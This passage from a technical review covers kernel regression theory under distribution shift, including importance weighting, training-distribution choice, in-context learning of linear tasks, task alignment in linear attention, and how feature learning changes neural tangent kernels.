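If λ = 0 and K is invertible, the weights have no effect, because the fitted function passes through every label anyway. This may be relevant to neural networks trained until they fit their data exactly. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) mentions earlier experiments in which the effect of importance weights faded as networks trained.

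Weighting matters most when the target is outside the kernel's function space. For example, suppose the target is x² and the kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′, so the model can express only straight lines through the origin. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the test inputs are uniform between 0 and ½. With unlimited data and a negligible ridge, unweighted regression gives a slope of 0.75, which is best for the training inputs, and a test error of 0.0125. Weighted regression gives a slope of 0.375 and a test error of 0.0008, sixteen times lower.

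If the target were a straight line through the origin, both methods would converge to it, and weighting would only discard the half of the examples with inputs above ½, which are the most informative about the slope. Without them, label noise adds eight times as much to the error, about 2ε²/P instead of ε²/(4P). Because of this extra error, when the noise has variance 1, weighting helps with the curved target only if there are more than about 150 examples.

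### Guarantees with and without weights

The theoretical guarantees follow the same pattern. As described earlier, Ma and colleagues showed that unweighted regression with a suitable ridge is nearly optimal in the worst case when the target is in the kernel's space and the density ratio never exceeds B. For targets outside the space, Della Vecchia and colleagues report that Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023) showed that unweighted regression fails to converge to the best approximation under the test distribution, so weights are necessary.

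Della Vecchia and colleagues compared the two methods for targets within the space. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues under the test distribution fall as ρ^(−b), and let r measure the target's smoothness, where r = ½ means that it just belongs to the space. Ignoring constants, their bounds on the squared error are

(B/P)^(2r/(2r + 1/b)) with weights

B × (1/P)^(2r/(2r + 1/b)) without weights

Both bounds fall at the same rate as P grows, but they depend differently on B. With r = ½ and eigenvalues that decay as slowly as the theory allows (b close to 1), a shift with B = 10 requires about 10 times as much data for the same guarantee if the samples are weighted, and about 100 times as much if they are not. Given Ma and colleagues' result, the factor of 100 may be an artefact of this particular analysis.

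Liu and Guo extended the guarantees to targets outside the kernel's space, and to other methods that suppress weak modes, such as gradient descent stopped early. For example, with the periodic kernel from the first section at s = 1, test inputs spread evenly over the interval, and a bounded density ratio, the bound on the squared error falls as P^(−0.75) for a triangle wave, which belongs to the kernel's space. For a square wave, which lies outside the space because it has jumps, the bound falls roughly as P^(−0.5). A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the bound about 32-fold for the triangle wave and about 10-fold for the square wave.

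When the density ratio has no upper limit, a few examples with huge weights can dominate the fit. Liu and Guo therefore also study weights capped at P^ν for a small positive ν. With P = 10,000 examples, the cap is 100 for ν = ½ and about 6 for ν = 0.2. The cap rises with the sample size, so the bias it causes eventually disappears. For sufficiently smooth targets within the space, capping the weights can bring the convergence rate arbitrarily close to the best possible.

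These guarantees exclude some ordinary shifts because they all require at least a finite mean square of w under the training distribution. For a Gaussian input with an unchanged mean, this holds only if the test variance is less than twice the training variance. Doubling the standard deviation of the inputs quadruples their variance, so none of the guarantees applies. Yet in linear regression with a linear target, this shift only quadruples the error when applied in every direction.

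Weighting can still bring large gains on real data. Della Vecchia and colleagues used four human activity recognition datasets, training on one person and testing on another, with weights estimated from the data. They also tested a version of weighted regression that needs less computation. It uses the Nyström method, which builds the fitted function from similarities to a small subset of the training points. The table gives the mean squared errors and training times.

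| Dataset | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted | Error, weighted Nyström | Time, weighted | Time, weighted Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1,785 s | 89 s |
| HARChildren | 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 809 s | 8 s |
| HHAR | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,034 s | 6.5 s |
| WISDM | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3,364 s | 10 s |

Weighting reduced the error by 38% to 51%. The Nyström version kept this gain while training 20 to 340 times faster, using between 1,100 and 1,800 of the 15,000 to 25,000 training points. The theory supports using so few points, since about √P log P are enough to keep the same rate for r = ½ and the slowest eigenvalue decay. The experiments do not show how much of the accuracy gain a better-chosen ridge could have achieved without weights. Two people may also perform the same activity differently, which would be a concept shift that weights cannot correct.

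### Worst-case rates and average-case predictions

A worst-case rate covers a whole class of targets and shifts, so a user can work out from it which methods are safe, and how quickly more data will help, without detailed knowledge of the problem. It is much less useful for predicting the error at a particular sample size, because the constants can be very large.

Della Vecchia and colleagues state their error bound explicitly. With 10,000 examples, no shift, labels between −1 and 1, and K(x, x) at most 1, the bound on the squared error at 95% confidence is above 10 for any ridge the theorem permits, whereas predicting zero everywhere gives a squared error of at most 1.

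The average-case formula predicts a specific error, so anyone who can estimate its inputs can use it to compare two ridges or two training distributions for the same task. The version given here assumes the same ridge for every example, so it doesn't cover importance weighting.

### Choosing which examples to train on

Weighting changes the influence of examples that the user already has. The user may also be able to choose which examples to collect. Canatar and colleagues used the shifted error formula to search for the best training distribution over a pool of images, with a fixed test distribution and a budget of P examples. Each step of the search works as follows:

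1. Convert one adjustable number per image into a set of sampling probabilities that add up to 1.
2. Compute the eigenvalues, eigenvectors and target coefficients under these probabilities.
3. Compute O by averaging products of the eigenvectors over the test distribution.
4. Solve for κ and calculate the error for the chosen P.
5. Differentiate the error with respect to the adjustable numbers, and change them slightly to reduce it.

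The search starts from equal probabilities. It is unlikely to put all the probability on a single image, as the search for the best test distribution can, because a model trained on only one image learns very little about the others.

The researchers applied this to MNIST images of 8s and 9s with the same kernel as in their search over test distributions, but the test distribution now gave every image equal probability. For P = 30, the resulting training distribution favoured typical digits, with the most probable images tending to be near the centre of their class, as measured by the kernel. Training on this distribution gave a lower error than sampling all images equally. The theory matched the measured errors of kernel regression and approximated those of networks with 2,000 units per layer.

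The best training distribution depended on the sample budget P. It was flatter for larger P, and a distribution that was best for a small P could do worse than others at a larger P.

The category kernel from the fourth section gives an example of this that does not rely on the Gaussian approximation. Suppose ten common categories each make up 9% of the test inputs and ten rare ones each make up 1%. The target is 1 everywhere, with no noise and no ridge, so the error is the share of test inputs from categories absent from the training set.

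| Share of training examples from common categories | Error, P = 10 | Error, P = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.100 |
| 90% (as in testing) | 0.44 | 0.037 |
| 61% | 0.55 | 0.0035 |

With either ten or 100 training examples, the best training distribution differs from the test distribution. With ten, it leaves out the rare categories, because each example from a common category is likely to cover far more test inputs. With 100, the common categories are almost certain to appear anyway, so the best distribution samples the rare ones much more often than they occur in testing.

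Canatar and colleagues note that the method requires the exact test distribution, which may not be available at training time. It also needs a label for every image in the pool, so it cannot be used to choose which unlabelled images to label. Its main use is to show which kinds of examples help at a given training set size.

### Pooling or ensembling several sources

Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals. Pooling fits one model to all the data, while ensembling fits a separate model to each source and averages their predictions. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares the two for linear regression when the sources have different average inputs but share a linear target and noise variance.

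They proved that pooling the data from two sources gives a lower error than averaging two separately trained models, if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the target's weights are random and each model uses its best ridge. For example, with 1,000 examples per source, 1,000 input directions and a noise variance of a fifth of the target's power, the error as a fraction of that power is 0.36 for a model trained on one source, 0.24 for the average of the two models and 0.15 for the pooled model. Averaging halves the variance from 0.23 to 0.115 but leaves the bias at 0.13. Pooling reduces both, because it estimates each coefficient from twice as much data.

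The earlier argument about the best ridge extends this result to any number of sources, any input covariances and any test distribution, as long as the sources share the target and the noise level. If the target weights are random with equal variance, pooled regression with the right ridge is the best linear estimate from the combined labels. An ensemble of ridge regressions is also a linear estimate from these labels, so it cannot do better on average.

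Without a ridge, ensembling can have a lower error than pooling. With 2,000 directions in the same example, the pooled model has as many examples as directions, so it is at its double-descent peak. The separate models each have half as many examples as directions, and their average has an error of 0.48. The paper's introduction says that pooling also has the lower error whenever both methods have more directions than examples, but according to the paper's formula, this depends on the noise. With 4,000 directions, ensembling is better if the noise variance exceeds 19% of the target's power.

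In simulations with cross-validated ridges and between 250 and 6,000 directions, the ensemble's error was 1.06 to 1.62 times that of the pooled model. Changing the distance and angle between the sources' averages had almost no effect, since a difference in averages affects only one direction among hundreds or thousands. Ramchandran and Mukherjee obtained the same results after splitting the data at random instead of by source. The simulations are therefore mainly evidence of how much dividing a dataset increases error.

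Their analysis does not show which method is better for a fixed target that favours some directions. It also assumes that the relation between input and label is the same in every source. Researchers originally proposed ensembling for data in which this relation differed between sources. The argument for pooling fails on such data because no single target generated all the labels.

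## In-context learning of linear tasks as a test under shift

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. A common simplified version uses linear tasks. The model is given a list of example pairs and one further input, and must predict that input's label. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression on this problem, in a setting they credit to Raventós and colleagues (2023). Training uses a fixed pool of tasks and testing uses new ones, which changes both the inputs and the best answer.

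### Contexts, tasks and the two best answers

A task is a vector β whose d components are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The researchers draw T tasks to form a fixed training pool. For each training example, they pick a task from the pool at random and generate ℓ inputs x_i with labels y_i = β·x_i plus noise of variance ε². They then add a final input x_q, the query, whose label the model must predict. The pairs and the query form one input z, called a context. With d = 5 and ℓ = 7, a context consists of 47 numbers. The sample size P is the number of contexts, not the number of pairs.

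At test time, β is a new draw from the Gaussian distribution. Because the labels y_i are part of the context, new tasks produce contexts that tasks from the pool would rarely or never produce. The best prediction for a given context also changes, because it depends on which tasks could have generated that context. The shift is therefore both a covariate shift and a concept shift.

If only the T pool tasks β_t are possible, the prediction with the lowest error is a weighted average of their answers:

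f_mem(z) = Σ w_t β_t·x_q / Σ w_t, where w_t = exp(−Σ(y_i − β_t·x_i)²/(2ε²))

This is the memorising solution. If β can be any draw from the Gaussian distribution, the best prediction is ridge regression on the pairs in the context, called the generalising solution:

f_gen(z) = x_q·(Σ x_i x_iᵀ + ε²I)⁻¹ Σ y_i x_i

Suppose d = 1, the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. For a context with the single pair x = 1, y = 0.5, the memorising solution estimates a slope of 0.96 and ridge regression estimates 0.40. With ten such pairs, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. If the true slope is 0.5, the longer context improves the ridge estimate but makes the memorising solution's estimate worse.

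The average training label for a given context is exactly f_mem(z), so the target coefficients a_ρ are those of the memorising solution. With unlimited data, kernel regression converges to this solution. Yet models trained on a limited pool of tasks often do well on new ones. Turnbull and Simon propose that these models do well before they have finished learning the memorising solution.

### Eigenfunctions by polynomial degree

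Like the Hermite ansatz, their method expands a rotation-invariant kernel in powers of z·z′, with coefficients c_p/p!, and assumes that the c_p fall quickly. Hermite polynomials are not the right eigenfunctions here, because the pairs in a context share a task and so the contexts are not Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon instead build the eigenfunctions one degree at a time:

1. Take all products of p components of z.
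2. Subtract from each product whatever polynomials of lower degree can reproduce on the training distribution.
3. Find the principal components of the remainder. These are the eigenfunctions of degree p, and each eigenvalue is c_p/p! times the component's variance.

They have not proved that this works in general, but they found that the results agreed very well with eigenfunctions computed numerically from 25,600 contexts, using four kernels and pools of 1 to 256 tasks.

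Few of these eigenfunctions matter for the target, and none of even degree do. The memorising solution is linear in the query and does not depend on the order of the pairs. Turnbull and Simon prove that, within this approximation, every eigenfunction with a nonzero target coefficient is linear in x_q and depends on the pairs only through sums over the context. The most important of these sums is S = Σ y_i x_i.

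| Degree | Leading function of the context | What it adds about the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_q alone | mean |
| 3 | S times x_q | covariance |
| 5 | products of two components of S, times x_q | skewness |
| 7 | products of three components of S, times x_q | kurtosis |

Skewness measures the asymmetry of a distribution, and kurtosis measures the weight of its tails. They correspond to the third and fourth cumulants. For a Gaussian distribution, these and all higher cumulants are zero.

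The pool with slopes 1 and −1 shows why the higher degrees produce memorising. Its memorising solution estimates the slope as tanh(S/ε²), which levels off at 1 and −1. The best straight-line approximation to this curve gives a shrunken estimate of the slope, much like the one from ridge regression. The cubic and higher terms in S bend the line towards the two pool tasks. This pool has the same mean and variance as the Gaussian distribution of new tasks and no skewness, so the bending comes from kurtosis and higher-order statistics.

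After the mean, the regression learns quadratic functions before degree-three ones, because a rotation-invariant kernel gives the quadratic eigenfunctions larger eigenvalues. There are roughly ℓ²d²/2 of these, and none of them contributes to the target. Since the learned fractions of all eigenfunctions can sum to at most P, Turnbull and Simon estimate that learning the degree-three terms takes about ℓ²d²/2 contexts, which is about 600 for d = 5 and ℓ = 7.

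### The error formula for a changed target

To predict the error on new tasks, Turnbull and Simon use their version of the shifted error formula, in which the target has new coefficients ã_ρ on the test distribution. The eigenfunctions are no longer uncorrelated on contexts from new tasks, so averaging the label times φ_ρ does not directly give ã_ρ. Multiplying the list of these averages by O⁻¹ corrects for the overlaps. The error is then

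E = Σ O_ρσ Δ_ρΔ_σ + [γ′/(1 − γ)](ε² + rᵀr) + u + ε², where Δ_ρ = ã_ρ − L_ρa_ρ

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance, which still depends on the training residuals r_ρ. Training cannot reduce the last two terms, which come from the part of the new labels that the eigenfunctions cannot express (u) and the noise in the query's label (ε²).

Learning the regression term of degree three reduces the bias, because a_ρ and ã_ρ are similar for that term. For a term that depends on the pool's skewness, ã_ρ is close to zero but a_ρ is not, so the term adds more bias as the learned fraction L_ρ approaches 1. More data therefore makes the prediction for new tasks worse.

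The off-diagonal entries of O matter too. The degree-one term predicts with the pool's mean task μ, which is of no use for a new task. The degree-three eigenfunction contains S minus its average over the pool, and this subtraction cancels part of μ. If the pool varies equally in all directions and the labels have no noise, the average predicted task after both terms is

gβ + (1 − g)μ, where g = ℓ/(ℓ + d + 1)

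With d = 5 and ℓ = 7, g is 0.54. It rises slowly with context length, reaching 0.94 at ℓ = 100.

### Three phases of learning

The main calculation used d = 5, ℓ = 7, a pool of 16 tasks and noise of variance 0.1. Turnbull and Simon ran kernel regression with up to 50,000 contexts, averaged over 20 trials with the same pool, and extended the theoretical curves to 10¹² contexts. The error on training tasks falls throughout and ends at that of the memorising solution. The error on new tasks goes through three phases:

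1. The regression learns the mean task. For a typical pool of 16 tasks, predicting with the mean gives an error about 6% higher than predicting zero.
2. It learns the degree-three terms. The error on new tasks falls close to that of ridge regression on the context and reaches its minimum.
3. It learns terms of higher degree, which pull each prediction towards the nearest pool task. The error on new tasks rises to that of the memorising solution.

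The theory matches the measurements very closely up to 50,000 contexts. The third phase lies beyond that range, so the late rise is still a prediction for this kernel.

Two choices made the experiment easier. First, the researchers used a special kernel without even-degree eigenfunctions, so the regression did not have to learn the useless quadratic ones. This kernel is not fully rotation-invariant, and they call it an informed guess that ordinary kernels would behave the same way. The theory also matched the measured errors well with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, for pools of 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks and up to about 25,600 contexts. Second, they rescaled the inputs in each context so that Σ x_i x_iᵀ was the same every time. This makes ridge regression on the context exactly a degree-three polynomial, which it would not be with ordinary contexts.

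Turnbull and Simon used random-feature models trained by gradient descent to reach the third phase, because these models can process far more data. They trained on about 3.4 billion contexts, with d = 4, ℓ = 5, eight tasks and 8,192 features. Between 10⁵ and 10⁶ contexts, the model learned the degree-three term and the error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution. From about 10⁷ contexts, the model began to learn the degree-five term and the error rose again. These results confirm the order of the phases in a model with fixed features, though the predicted curves are for kernel regression with a different setup.

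The formula failed for tasks with d = 1, where the measured error exceeded the prediction near the double-descent peak. Gaussian data with the same means and covariances followed the prediction, so the failure comes from the Gaussian approximation, not from the eigenfunctions. Turnbull and Simon found no such failure in higher dimensions.

### Why a larger pool helps

Researchers already knew that training on more tasks makes models better at new ones. In the theory, this is due to the shape of the task pool. Replacing the pool in the memorising solution with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance. A pool therefore causes errors on new tasks because its mean and covariance differ from theirs and because its higher cumulants are not zero. Each entry of these differences shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks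 in the pool. For example, the skewness of a random pool along any one direction is typically about 0.6 with 16 tasks and 0.15 with 256.

A small pool of tasks can work well if its mean and covariance are right. Turnbull and Simon placed four tasks in three dimensions at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that they had mean zero and equal variance in every direction. In a single run with 96 pairs per context, a random-feature model learned to predict new tasks almost perfectly. It showed no sign of memorising after nearly a billion contexts, although the theory implies that it eventually would. The same result is impossible with d or fewer tasks in d dimensions, because the pool doesn't vary in every direction and the degree-three terms learn nothing about the missing directions.

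They also trained random-feature models on pools of 1 to 1,024 tasks, with d = 8 and ℓ = 15. On new tasks, the models' error stayed close to that of the memorising solution with pools of up to four tasks, then approached that of ridge regression as the pool grew to about 64 tasks. They stopped training once a model came within 0.01 of the best degree-three error, so the experiment shows how pool size affects the quality of the degree-three solution but not when memorising begins.

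Some terms above degree three help. Ridge regression uses a matrix inverse, which a degree-three polynomial only approximates. One degree-five term corrects the approximation and, for d = 8 and ℓ = 15 without noise, raises the recovered share of a new task from 0.63 to 0.84. Learning degree-five terms helps overall only when this correction outweighs the harm from the pool's skewness.

### Transformers trained on altered pools

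Transformers change their internal features during training, so the kernel theory does not describe them directly. Turnbull and Simon tested one of its predictions, that removing higher cumulants from the task pool should delay memorisation when the number of tasks is fixed. They trained transformers with 12 layers of width 256 for 300,000 steps of 64 contexts each, with d = 8, ℓ = 16 and noise of variance 0.25. Every pool had 256 tasks, a mean of exactly zero and a variance of exactly 1 in every direction. In two of the three kinds of pool, they paired each task β with −β, which removes all skewness, and adjusted the tasks to reduce the kurtosis.

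| Pool | Size of third cumulant | Size of fourth cumulant | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draws | 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | generalises, then memorises |
| Mirrored, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.4 | generalises for longer, then memorises |
| Mirrored, almost no kurtosis | 0 | at most 0.002 | generalises throughout |

The cleanest comparison is between the two mirrored pools, which differ mainly in kurtosis. Kurtosis alone determined whether the model memorised within this amount of training. Comparisons with the ordinary pool are less clean because it is also skewed. Each pool has its own memorising solution, but these solutions have similar errors on new tasks, so they do not explain the different timing.

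The experiment shows that the number of tasks does not by itself determine when a transformer memorises. It is also consistent with transformers learning the pool's statistics in order of degree, but it does not measure that order directly. The theory does not predict the number of steps. The transformer trained on the pool with almost no kurtosis might also memorise with longer training, since higher cumulants remain. All of these results concern linear tasks with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon expect the same explanation to hold for other kinds of in-context learning but do not test this.

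### Task alignment in linear attention

A different question is what happens when the new tasks favour other directions than the training tasks did. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, answered it for a simpler model. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input, and linear attention is a version without the usual nonlinear weighting. After a standard simplification, the model's prediction is

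x_q·(G(d/ℓ)S + h(1/ℓ)Σ y_i²)

where training sets the matrix G and the vector h. Fitting these d(d + 1) numbers is ridge regression on fixed features, so this too is a kernel method, but all of its features have degree three.

The training tasks have covariance C and the test tasks have covariance C̃. Letey and colleagues let d, ℓ, T and P grow large together, with ℓ and T proportional to d and P proportional to d². The error then has two parts. One depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other measures misalignment:

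misalignment = (1/d) × trace of C̃M

When P exceeds d² and there is no ridge, the matrix M is approximately

M = q(R + σI)⁻¹ + σ²(R + σI)⁻²

R is the average of ββᵀ over the T training tasks, and q is the error on the training tasks multiplied by d²/P. The effective noise σ is (d/ℓ)(c + ε²), where c is the average variance of the training tasks per direction. σ reflects how poorly a context of limited length determines its task.

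In a direction where the training tasks have variance s, the model recovers a share s/(s + σ) of a new task. The second term of M is a bias, equal to the square of the missing share σ/(s + σ). The first term comes from random errors in the fitted parameters. Both terms are largest in directions where the training tasks vary least. Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression recovers the same share at the end of its second phase, apart from a correction that shrinks as 1/ℓ, so the two models then give nearly the same answer.

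More varied training does not always help. Suppose the variances of the training tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 2, contexts have length 2d, there are 4d² contexts and ε² is 0.01. The test tasks have the same total variance in every row, and the formula gives these errors:

| Test tasks | T = d/2 | Unlimited T |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| All along the strongest training direction | 0.58 | 0.33 |
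| All along the weakest training direction | 1.30 | 1.46 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.01. With more training tasks, the model relies more on the context in the directions where tasks vary, which also lets more of the context's noise into the prediction. For test tasks along the weakest direction, this adds noise without any benefit, because the model has barely learned to use the context in that direction. Simulations by Letey and colleagues with d = 120 agreed with the theory and showed the same dependence on alignment.

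They also tested whether the misalignment measure predicts the errors of a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, with d = 20. They fixed the training covariance and varied the test covariance. The rank correlation with the transformer's measured error was 0.99 for their measure and 0.98 for a version that uses only (R + σI)⁻¹. It was 0.96 for the trace of C̃C⁻¹, which ignores the limited number of tasks and pairs, and 0.39 for a common measure of similarity between representations. The full formula therefore ranks test distributions only slightly better than the second and third measures, which are much simpler. All the test covariances had the same principal directions as the training covariance, so the experiment did not cover rotated ones.

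As in kernel regression, training on the test distribution is not always best. Letey and colleagues studied tasks whose variance along each direction falls as a power of the direction's rank. With few training tasks, making the variance fall more steeply in training than in testing reduced the error, because the model learned the most important directions better. If the variance fell too steeply, the model did not learn the other directions. The advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew.

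The length of the context can also shift. In this model, longer test contexts always reduce the error, because averaging over more pairs reduces the noise in S. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) found the same for linear attention with yes-or-no labels, but more training contexts did not always make the predicted probabilities better calibrated, even when training and test tasks had the same distribution.

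### What each model can express

Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot represent the memorising solution because it has no features above degree three. For the pool with slopes 1 and −1, its estimate is a straight line in S, so it cannot level off at the two pool tasks. Its error on new tasks can still rise as P approaches d², where there are as many contexts as parameters, but this is double descent and the error falls again. The later, lasting rise requires a model that can learn higher degrees, such as kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel or a transformer.

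This difference also explains an apparent conflict over the word "memorise". Letey and colleagues describe linear attention as forced to memorise its training tasks when T is below d. They find that the error changes abruptly at T = d when the contexts are very long and numerous, provided the training distribution varies in every direction. Below that point, the pool of training tasks doesn't cover every direction, and the model cannot recover the part of a new task that lies in the uncovered ones. Unlike the memorising solution, it doesn't pick out individual tasks from the pool. Adding tasks removes this limitation completely once the pool covers every direction, but the pool's higher cumulants fade only gradually, so a sufficiently flexible model can still memorise a pool much larger than d, as the transformers trained on 256 ordinary tasks in eight dimensions did.

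## What the theory says about the reliability of trained neural networks

The kernel results apply to a trained network only to the extent that it behaves like kernel regression. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks. With enough width and suitable random initialisation, the network's prediction very probably stays within any chosen tolerance of the kernel's prediction, throughout training and at every input in a bounded region. If the tolerance is 0.01, the root-mean-square errors of the network and the kernel therefore differ by at most 0.01 on any test distribution within that region, even if it differs from the training distribution.

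Narrower networks depart from this limit. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) calculates the leading correction for random-feature regression and finds that it depends on how the features at training and test inputs vary together. Two models whose training kernels have the same statistics can therefore have different test errors, and a width that is large enough when test inputs come from the training distribution may be too small under distribution shift. Feature learning departs further from the limit because it changes the kernel.

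### How training changes the kernel

A two-layer linear network shows the mechanism. Its output is w·Wx, where the matrix W holds the first layer's weights and w the second layer's. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, write its tangent kernel as

K(x, x′) = ‖w‖² x·x′ + (Wx)·(Wx′)

When training starts from small weights, W soon has only one active direction. The second term is then f(x)f(x′)/‖w‖², the scaled product of the network's outputs at x and x′. As these outputs approach the labels, the kernel gains a mode with the shape of the labels.

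Jiang and colleagues measured this in nonlinear networks with the kernel-target alignment, yᵀKy/(‖y‖²‖K‖), where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The alignment equals 1 when K is proportional to yyᵀ. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes at several learning rates, starting each run from the same weights and stopping at roughly the same training loss. With larger learning rates, the final alignment was higher and more of the label vector lay along the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

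With a fixed learning rate, the kernel's largest eigenvalue tends to grow until training is barely stable and then fluctuates around that level, which is called the edge of stability. Most of the increase in alignment came in short bursts while this eigenvalue was falling. In three such periods, alignment rose by 0.0029, 0.0048 and 0.0065 per step. In the two periods between them, when the eigenvalue was rising, alignment changed by 0.0003 and −0.0014 per step. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern.

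Jiang and colleagues connect alignment to test performance through an error bound proportional to √(yᵀK⁻¹y/P), which shrinks as the labels move towards the kernel's leading eigenvectors. They also saw the test loss improve after these bursts. But such a bound requires a kernel chosen without using the labels. If K is yyᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity, yᵀK⁻¹y is just below 1 for any labels, even random ones. A network that has only memorised its labels can therefore also have high alignment after training.

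Göring, London and colleagues (2025) used shuffled labels to separate feature learning from generalisation (*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*). They first confirmed that feature learning can greatly reduce error. On staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, networks trained on more than about 1,000 examples had errors orders of magnitude below those of their initial tangent kernels. On CIFAR-10, a wide image network and its kernel performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

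They then tested whether the amount of change in the kernel predicts this advantage. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. On staircase functions, true labels produced more change from about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output removed that difference while leaving the test error almost the same. Another measure, based on how the last layer represents features, gave the opposite of the expected result. With 20,000 examples, the network trained on shuffled labels showed the pattern usually associated with feature learning but had a test loss of 6.4, while the network trained on true labels had a test loss of 0.0000002 without showing that pattern.

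Feature learning therefore explains large gains on some targets, but how much the kernel changes is a poor predictor of whether a network has made such a gain. All these comparisons used test data from the same distribution as the training data.

### Alignment on training inputs and errors elsewhere

Kernel-target alignment uses the kernel's values only at training inputs, whereas the bias under shift, rᵀOr, depends on the eigenfunctions at test inputs. In the earlier example of cats, dogs and a coloured pixel, the kernel gives weight w₁ to the correct rule and w₂ to the rule that gives the opposite label when the pixel is yellow. Every training image has a red pixel, so the alignment is exactly 1 for any weights, but the weights determine whether the model classifies images with a yellow pixel correctly. The training labels don't determine which weight to increase, because both rules fit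 them perfectly.

Ordinary correlations cause a milder version of the problem. In the linear network, the first direction that W acquires is the average of the label times the input, so it includes any input component correlated with the target. Suppose the target is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it in training, with both variances equal to 1. The learned feature is then x₁ + 0.9x₂. Regression on this feature alone has a matched error of 0.045, but the error rises to 0.85 if the correlation is −0.9 in testing. The original linear kernel would learn x₁ exactly from enough noise-free examples and make no error in either case. The network would also correct the mistake with further training, so the damage depends on how far the kernel has narrowed and whether training stops at that point.

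### Reusing a learned kernel on another task

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculated how well such a narrowed kernel works on a second task. In their model, an infinitely wide linear network learns a source task, and its frozen features are then used for kernel regression on a target task. The inputs have D uncorrelated components of equal variance, and α is the cosine of the angle between the source and target weights.

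With unlimited source data, the frozen kernel is proportional to x·x′ + χ(u·x)(u·x′), where u is the source direction and χ grows with the strength of feature learning. For P = νD noise-free target examples, a target of power 1 and no ridge, their result can take the form

E = (1 − ν)[1 − α² + α²/(1 + χν)²]

The matched error formula gives the same result for this kernel. With ν = ½ and χ = 4, the error is 0.50 for an unrelated source task, 0.39 for α = 0.5 and 0.06 for an identical task. Source training never increases the error here because it strengthens one mode without weakening the others.

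Training on limited source data adds a random direction to the kernel and a term that mixes this direction with the source direction. According to the formula, source training can raise the target error, but only if the mixing term is strong enough to make some direction weaker than it was in the original kernel.

Very strong feature learning is riskier because the kernel keeps only one direction. With plentiful source data, the error is 1 − α² no matter how many target examples there are. For α = 0.8 the error is 0.36, and a network without source training does better once ν exceeds 0.64. All of this 0.36 comes from directions the kernel no longer contains, so an input shift that quadruples the test variance in those directions raises the error to 1.44.

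Training two-layer ReLU networks on one task mostly helped them learn another. A network trained on 10,000 images to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, then on 200 images to separate two others, had a lower test loss on the second task than a network trained from scratch. The benefit shrank as the number of images for the second task grew. Training first on a linear function helped a network learn that function's square, but training first on a fifth-degree function did not help it learn a quadratic function with a similar direction. In all these cases the network received new labels for the second task, so the results do not show what happens when the inputs shift and nobody retrains the model.

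*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) suggests that something like spectral bias persists in networks that learn features. In its heuristic calculation, the features of a target network become learnable one at a time as the sample grows, and each feature that is not yet learnable adds an error proportional to its squared weight. A shift that makes the unlearned features more important should raise the error, much as amplifying unlearned modes does in kernel regression.

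### Matched and shifted accuracy in real networks

Tripuraneni and colleagues predicted that error with a distribution shift is linearly related to error without one, for random-feature models that differ only in their number of features. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar linear relationships among more than 3,000 trained models that differed in almost everything. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

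| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
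| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, changing the training time, sample size or model settings moved models along the line but not off it. Kernel machines and random-feature models lay on the same line as deep networks. On this shift, then, learning features made models more accurate, but no more robust than other models with the same in-distribution accuracy.

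The observed lines do not directly confirm the random-feature prediction, because that prediction concerns squared error and varies only the number of features. Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a different model, in which two equally common classes have inputs that are Gaussian around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The shift multiplies μ by m and σ by s, and also moves the class means in a random direction. In many dimensions that direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the move has little effect, and the shift multiplies the probit of every classifier's accuracy by about m/s. With m = 0.7 and s = 1, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5%, and 80% falls to 72%.

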